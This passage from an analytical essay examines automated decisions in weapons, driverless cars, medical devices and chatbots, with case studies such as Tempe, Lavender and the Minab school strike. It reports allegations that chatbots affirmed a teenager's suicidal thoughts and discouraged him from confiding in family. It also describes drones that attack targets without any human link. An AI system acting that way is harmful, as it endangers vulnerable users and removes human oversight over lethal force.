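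Automation's share of the blame is harder to establish. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had several causes: the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, the criteria for labelling something an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the rules for firing were too loose. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures.

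The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, was more critical of the automation. As quoted in MIT Technology Review, it called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and described the design as suited to heavy missile attacks. It also found that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told the batteries to hold fire. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an army briefing had already recommended running the system manually.

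The word "autonomous" can be misread in these documents. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was in "autonomous mode" and connects this to the battery's communications equipment. The phrase seems to mean that the battery was working without contact with other units, not that it fired by itself.

### Kargu-2, a Ukrainian test and the V2U

In 2021 a panel of United Nations experts wrote that the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from a Turkish company, might have attacked people on its own in Libya the year before. Many articles have since treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel's claim is an inference, and the evidence for it is thin. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by New Scientist, notes that the UN report gave no specifics. A drone that can attack by itself may also have a mode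 in which a person flies it, so finding one on a battlefield does not show whether it was acting on its own that day.

A better-supported case comes from Ukraine. The drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told journalists in 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had tested fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says there were ten drones. They flew three to five kilometres towards the front for about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyi called "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets and attacked them. They had no link to anyone and sent back no pictures. Afterwards the unit flew piloted drones over the area, found several dead or wounded soldiers and a destroyed truck, and attributed these losses to the autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal reports that two Russian soldiers were killed.

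Kokhanovskyi supplied the technology but said he had not been present, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. No recording shows the attacks. Other weapons could have caused the same damage in a battle zone, so the evidence linking the drones to the casualties is where and when the unit found the casualties. If the account is true, autonomous drones had killed soldiers well before the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

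The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is closer to the Molniya. Ukraine's military intelligence classes it as a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and then dive onto it. The parts that Ukrainian intelligence identified include a Jetson Orin, a Sony light sensor and a Swiss microcontroller, according to International Business Times. The drone also carries photographs of the terrain to compare with its camera picture, from which Ukrainian intelligence infers that Russia wants to depend less on satellite navigation, which Ukrainian jamming disrupts.

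The strongest evidence about the V2U comes from its parts, and it is much less clear what the drone has selected and attacked without a person. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, believes that Russia has been using the drone to train its neural network. He says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* that he had seen a camera and a computer without a control antenna only on the V2U until the same combination turned up on a Molniya. That suggests the technology is spreading from one model to another, though he was judging from recovered hardware rather than Russian plans.

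### Why armies want them

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let drones find their own targets. Many pilots steer by radio, and an enemy who jams the link can stop the drone, as happened to the two that failed before Lipa's attack. A drone that finds its own target has no link to jam and no control signal to detect. Beskrestnov warned Ukrainians that a drone detector would no longer save them.

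Kramer reports that drone pilots have also become prime targets as drones have taken over the battlefield. A weapon that needs no pilot during the attack removes some of that danger. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, argues in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that using robots and drones to fight wherever possible saves soldiers' lives. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he adds that Ukraine cannot hold back while Russia builds drones with no communication links.

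However, none of this requires leaving the choice of target entirely to the weapon. Last-mile guidance already defeats jamming in the final approach, where jamming often matters most, and a person still chooses what to hit. Full target selection adds to this mainly when jamming blocks the pilot's view before any target appears, or when one person launches more drones than they can watch.

The need for speed is a better argument for automated targeting in defence than in attack. If dozens of missiles arrive at once, a crew may not have time to examine each one, which is why the Patriot was so heavily automated. But the crew that hit the Tornado in Iraq was not under that kind of heavy attack, and a short delay would probably have saved the plane. An attack on a filling station can wait an hour, so speed is no reason to let software choose the target.

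### Would they make fewer mistakes?

Some experts expect weapons with AI to be safer than those without it. Kramer reports their argument that a weapon with a camera can check what it will hit before it strikes, whereas an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot. Unlike a shell, a drone could break off its attack if a school bus stopped at the target, provided its makers had trained it to recognise buses and turn away.

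This argument compares AI with weapons that cannot see at all. AI compares less favourably with a piloted drone, because the pilot can see too. Supporters also claim that self-targeting drones are more precise than human pilots, but a drone can hit the exact centre of a truck and still have chosen the wrong truck.

Opponents worry most about unpredictability, because the makers cannot test the drone in every scene it might encounter. If Kushnikov is right that the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained in virtual reality, every real street was to some extent a distribution shift. Smoke, snow or a billboard showing a tank might change the scores in ways that did not appear during training.

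Surrender is even harder to recognise. A model whose only categories are "soldier" and "truck" cannot classify a soldier as surrendering unless its makers add a category for that and find enough examples to train it. Nobody was watching the camera feed in the test near Bakhmut, so nobody would have seen a soldier raise his hands. Kokhanovskyi said that everything the drones found in the area would be destroyed.

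A program that looks for propane tanks might not detect people at all, so civilians who enter the area and walk past a tank would not lower its score. A careful maker could add a rule against attacking when people are near, but soldiers might turn the rule off because an enemy could exploit it by staying close to civilians.

Good measurements could settle part of this argument, but there are very few. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a rate it called unacceptable. That matches the two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots reportedly shot down (2 out of 11 is 18 per cent). The figure is rough because eleven engagements are so few. If they were independent, they would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also reflects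 the combined performance of crew and machine, in one war, with software from more than twenty years ago.

The published figures for drones don't measure errors. The Bumblebee's manufacturer counted more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring, but not how many hit the right target. Fedorov said that Ukraine's fully autonomous drones had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea and killed no civilians. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that statement without the number of attacks and an independent check of what they hit.

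Even a well-measured error rate would apply only to places like the test site. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. At a front with 20 tanks and 20 other vehicles, it will on average flag 19 tanks and 0.2 other vehicles as tanks, so about one flag in a hundred is wrong. In a town with 2 tanks and 200 other vehicles, it will on average flag 1.9 tanks and 2 other vehicles, so about half its flags are wrong. A human pilot with the same two rates would do no better in the town, so a fair comparison would have to test both in the same place.

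## Self-driving cars, medical devices and chatbots

Driverless cars' mistakes are much better documented than those of armed drones, because US companies must report crashes to the federal government. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

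Engineers class these cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions without a person supervising. Most systems available to ordinary buyers are Level 2, so the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over.

### How a driverless car chooses its next move

Designs differ, and some newer ones merge several of these steps into one large model, but a typical car works roughly like this:

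1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings.
2. Learned models turn the measurements into a list of objects, each with a label such as "cyclist", a position and a speed.
3. Another model predicts where each object may go next and how likely each path is. It might give a cyclist a 90 per cent chance of riding straight on and a 10 per cent chance of turning left.
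4. A planner compares many possible paths for the car. It gives each one a cost, which rises with the risk of a collision and also with things like hard braking and delay.
5. The car steers and brakes along the cheapest path for a fraction of a second, and then the cycle starts again.

The cycle repeats several times a second, so nobody could approve each move. Waymo employs remote staff whom a car can contact for help interpreting an unusual scene, but they do not brake the car when a child runs into the road.

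### The death in Tempe

Several of these steps went wrong in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

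The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that it wouldn't interfere with the test software.

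The board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and the board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's lax oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

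The software could not recognise what was in front of it, and nothing in these findings suggests that it had a wrong goal. Uber's engineers had decided months or years earlier how the car should treat a doubtful alarm, and the same one-second delay applied on every road where it drove. Uber was relying on a person on the loop to make up for that delay, but she was not watching that night.

### Why the trolley problem fits badly

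In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, turned this into an online game about driverless cars with failed brakes. Players chose whom the car should spare, for example an elderly pedestrian or a young one, and the game collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

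In the game, the car has exactly two options, each is certain to kill someone, and the car knows who the people are. A real planner works with probabilities, doesn't know who the people are, and can nearly always brake. It also makes most of its important choices before an emergency.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that could hide a child. On an invented estimate, a child steps out once in every 100,000 passes. At 25 miles per hour, 20 per cent of those children would be seriously injured, and at 15 miles per hour only 2 per cent. If the fleet passes such vans a million times a year, the faster speed leads to two serious injuries a year and the slower speed to 0.2. Slowing down over a stretch of 50 metres adds about three seconds to each pass, or about 830 hours a year across the fleet. Someone has to decide in advance how much delay is worth accepting to prevent 1.8 serious injuries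 a year, and build that decision into the car's planning software.

A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 was closer to this example than to the trolley problem. A Waymo hit a child who ran into the road in front of it, causing minor injuries. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision. A car has about an eighth as much kinetic energy at 6 miles per hour as at 17, so braking did a great deal of good even though it didn't prevent the collision. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation.

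As in the trolley problem, designers do trade some people's safety against other people's. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre moves its own passengers closer to oncoming traffic. But this shifts only a small risk from one person to another, and such passes almost never hurt anyone.

### Injuries and deaths per mile

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It builds the human figures from police crash records for the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Smart Cities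 Dive reports the resulting rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Who computed it | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious enough to report to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

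It is too early to make the same claim about deaths. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports 1.10 US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate, about three people would die over the distance that Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as the national average would have a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

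The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. The first was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a car with no driver, because Uber's car in Tempe had someone at the wheel. In the second, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, another car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Three crashes divided by Waymo's miles can't be fairly compared with the national rate, which counts deaths rather than crashes and includes rural roads and freeways.

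### How far the comparison can be trusted

Waymo has an interest in reporting good figures, but outsiders can check them because the crash reports are public and the company releases its mileage. The best evidence that the advantage is real comes from the IIHS, which found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent, though from an earlier period and only about 50 million miles.

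Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because it assumes that about a third of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the gap between its cars and human drivers would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and leaves a case out if it can't get the report in time. Three more cases would double its total, but the rate would still be about 90 per cent below the human one.

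Critics object more to the choice of comparison. Infobae reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers of recent models. This answers the objection about old cars better than the one about distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't yet compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

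The averages also combine cities with different results. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. These results can't be extended to Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same kind of problem, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were driving into flooded streets. Waymo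 said the latest freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo's cars have also sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then driven past it, in one case in Austin while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software fix worked, since most of the violations it is reviewing came after the company said every car had it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

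Cars with a fault like this can still have a low crash rate. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in many thousands of miles, and a child is in front of the bus on only a few of those occasions, the fault may cause no injuries for years. Even so, each time a car drives past a stopped bus, it risks killing someone.

### Devices that treat patients on their own

Most medical AI advises a clinician, but some devices have acted alone for decades. Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a person in 1980. The device detects dangerously fast heart rhythms and can stop them with an electric shock. Someone whose heart stops pumping loses consciousness within seconds, so the patient cannot approve the shock, and a doctor would arrive too late.

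The device's rules are mostly fixed, and it did not learn them from examples. Under a common setting, it treats the rhythm as an emergency if 30 of the last 40 heartbeats came less than 320 milliseconds apart, which is faster than about 188 beats a minute. Further rules check whether the fast rhythm could be harmless, as it is when someone is running. An engineer can read out exactly why the device delivered a shock.

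Small changes to such numbers can affect who survives. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss and colleagues (2012) divided 1,500 patients into three groups. In one group, the defibrillator acted only at 200 beats a minute or more, instead of starting at 170. Compared with patients on the usual settings, this group had 79 per cent fewer first episodes of unnecessary treatment and a 55 per cent lower risk of death. The mortality estimate is uncertain because few patients died in any group.

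Automated insulin delivery is more complicated, because the device has to plan ahead. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a pump gives insulin. Control-IQ, a widely used American system, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. It gives more insulin if the predicted level is too high, and reduces or stops it if the level is too low. An overdose can kill, and the danger is greatest at night, when the wearer is asleep and cannot correct the pump.

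*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested the system in a study of 168 people. The share of time that users spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the comparison group's share stayed at 59 per cent.

These pumps mostly run on equations that engineers wrote. Some adjust themselves to the wearer. The iLet, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2023, starts with only the wearer's weight and adapts its doses from day to day, but engineers specified how it adapts.

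Researchers are starting to use learned models in automated insulin delivery. Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin program and tested both on 15 adults under supervision. Participants' blood glucose was in the target range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. These averages are reassuring, but the trial was too small and short to show how the network would respond to a rare pattern of illness, exercise and missed meals.

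### Diagnosis and prescriptions without a clinician

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 patients in primary care. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. If 200 out of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 26 of them, who could lose their sight but would be unlikely to die of the mistake.

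Mistakes are more serious when a program checks skin marks for cancer, because an untreated melanoma can kill. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, conditionally recommended DERM, which can rule out skin cancer from a photograph without a dermatologist. The recommendation runs for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Like IDx-DR, DERM uses models trained on labelled images.

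In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes the riskiest categories, such as addictive painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can renew on its own. Even a routine renewal can be dangerous, for example if a patient taking a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

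Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and agreement with a doctor does not show that either was right. The 250 supervised renewals are a more relevant test, though a small one. Even if doctors found no dangerous errors among them, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent.

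### The lawsuits over suicides

Chatbots are a harder case because they don't steer cars or release drugs. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship over several months, and that the company had designed the product to keep children attached to it. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

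Character.AI argued that the US constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

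The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT affirmed their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him make plans. OpenAI denied causing his death in its answer to the suit that November. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, four of them over suicides. At the start of 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT had caused any of these deaths.

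OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. This makes the families' account more plausible in general, but does not show what happened in any one case. People may also seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair, so a death after long conversations does not by itself show that the conversations contributed to it. Court cases also do not show how many people a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a doctor.

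### Is influencing a decision making one?

In the ordinary sense, persuading someone to do something isn't making the decision for them. If Maria talks her brother into leaving his job, he is the one who resigns. This seems less clear when the person being persuaded is a child, is seriously ill or has come to trust only one adviser. Laws that protect children from manipulation by adults reflect such differences.

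A chatbot can be compared with a volunteer on a crisis line. The volunteer makes decisions on which a caller's life may depend, such as whether to keep the caller talking or send an ambulance, but nobody would say that the volunteer decided the death if the caller died. A chatbot likewise does not decide what the person does next, but it does in effect decide what to say. The replies it chooses from may differ in how likely the person is to survive, and usually nobody reviews its choice before it appears.

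A chatbot's reply to someone who has told it that they want to die can count as a life-and-death decision without almost everything else counting too, such as a radio station's choice of a sad song. Unlike the song choice, the reply depends on what the person has just written, so the information that a life is at stake is in the chatbot's input, whether or not the model understands it.

### Where each system falls

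Whether these systems make decisions depends on which of the three senses of deciding is used. None of the systems can be held accountable for what it does, so the last column names those who might be.

| System | Decides in effect? | With understanding? | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes, how to steer and brake | No | The operating company |
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes, whether to shock | No | The maker and the doctor who set it |
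| Insulin pump | Yes, especially while the wearer sleeps | No | The maker |
| Retina or skin program | Yes, if no clinician checks the result | No | The maker and the clinic |
| Prescription software | Yes, once doctors stop checking | Disputed | The company |
| Chatbot | Its reply, but not the person's act | Disputed | The company, if courts agree |

The defibrillator is unusual among these systems because it acts on one identifiable person who may be about to die. Most of the other decisions change a small risk for many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If a change to the model raised their weekly risk of death by one in 100,000, about 12 more people would die every week.

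Nobody could identify those 12 by reading individual conversations, because people would have died without the change too. Similarly, Moss and colleagues could show that fewer patients died in the group with the higher defibrillator threshold, but not which survivors would have died without it. A harmful setting, or a wrongly learned goal that slightly raised the risk, would be just as hard to spot unless someone compared groups.

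## When a person approves what the machine proposes

A defibrillator acts before anyone can check it, but armed forces say their targeting software makes proposals that a person accepts or rejects. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions in the Iran campaign, including "what not to shoot and when to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). A month later he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop in this process" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

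A person may well approve each strike the machine proposes, but they only make a real decision if they have time to examine the proposal, some information that did not come from the machine, enough skill to recognise a mistake, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. Stanislav Petrov knew enough to doubt the false missile alarm in 1983, but he had to break protocol to act on his doubts, according to Arab News.

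Cooper also said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and could start before the war began.

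### What a weak review lets through

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them (10 per cent) are wrong, and a reviewer approves all the correct ones. If the reviewer catches 20 per cent of the mistakes, 80 get through and about 8 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent, 10 get through and about 1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong.

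The number of proposals matters too. Arab News reported that Israeli analysts used to find about 50 targets a year, and could find up to 100 a day with AI systems. Suppose a hypothetical team proposes 100 targets a month, 10 of them wrong, and catches 90 per cent of its mistakes, so that one gets through. With software, it proposes 1,000 a month at the same error rate. If it has so little time for each that it catches only 20 per cent of the mistakes, 80 get through. The extra proposals increase the number of missed mistakes tenfold, and the weaker review multiplies that by eight.

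Catching mistakes is easy for a reviewer who rejects nearly everything. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 wrong proposals but also rejects a third of the 900 correct ones, 300 correct proposals are lost. An army might accept that, since it can often strike later. In a hospital, some of those 300 could be correct diagnoses of tumours, which would then go untreated.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli targeting program that marks people, whereas most such software marks buildings or vehicles. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they had. As many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point, according to the summary in Fortune (2024).

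Early in the war, the army let officers adopt these lists without checking why the program had marked someone. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, compared with more than 1,500 at 20 minutes a name. Common Dreams reports that another officer told Abraham they had checked more carefully at first.

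The officers also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the program's identifications were wrong. Abraham reports that this figure came from a manual check of a few hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

The officers spent most of the 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. They assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not identify a man listed by mistake, such as a civil defence worker whose movements and contacts resembled a militant's. The data behind the program included some civil defence workers. Spending longer on the same check would not have shown whether such a man was a militant.

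The Israeli military rejects this account. It says the computer's data is only advisory and humans make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Its statement also described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

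Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune says it could not verify the officers' claims. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, the crucial human decision came earlier but mattered just as much, because a commander who accepts a lower level of confidence accepts more wrong names, however long officers then spend on each.

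### The school in Minab

The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the strike on the school in Minab. In October 2026, officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The fullest account comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg without giving their names. It appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) and describes a series of mistakes:

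1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting. The database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
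3. Before the war, staff entered the site with other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
4. With Maven, staff did much of the work of preparing target lists in minutes, where it had taken hours in earlier conflicts.
5. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one.
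6. On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The wrong label was an intelligence failure that had been in the database for years, and planners working without AI would have inherited it too. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again after 2019 without updating the database, and that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. This fits the suggestion in *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* that old information was the cause.

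It is less clear which images the planners used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found the images were about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date them to around 2019, when commercial images already showed a playground. Either the planners' images were older than that, or they did show signs of a school and nobody recognised them.

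AI may have contributed in two ways. It sped up the preparation of target lists, which left less time for anyone to have doubts. The officials also say that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though they could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work says Palantir has since added a function that looks for such problems and has already caught some.

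If the officials are right, this was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data would have taken the lack of a warning to mean the data was current, although Maven apparently had no reliable way to check.

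Nobody knows whether a slower process would have saved the school. The people who reviewed the building in earlier years didn't correct the database either, even though they were not preparing 1,000 strikes in a day. The officials are also unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions. A link between the analyst's note and the main database would probably have helped more than an extra hour for each target.

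The case also shows why adding reviewers can help less than it seems to. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all helped check targets. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of the mistakes would let through only about 3 of 100 wrong targets. But a mistake in a database entry can get past all five if they all rely on that entry.

This matters well beyond one strike because more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Kahn and colleagues cite an army corps that used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing routine work, but a smaller staff also means fewer people who might happen to know that a building has become a school.

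United Nations investigators held people responsible. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

### Experiments on bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about identifying military aircraft. Participants first learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. They then saw ten partly hidden planes, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and judged whether each was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, they next received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

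People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50 per cent, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

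Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. As a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

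The result is encouraging for armies, but it has limits. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the gap in the main result remained after a statistical adjustment for this. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. And the experiment could not measure errors of omission, the kind that officials describe at Minab.

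Professionals can do much worse on a task they know well when the machine's suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

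So a reviewer who catches only a fifth of the machine's mistakes is plausible. Because the scale has several steps, some wrong categories lead only to an unnecessary follow-up, not a missed cancer. Experience clearly helped, but even the experts accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions.

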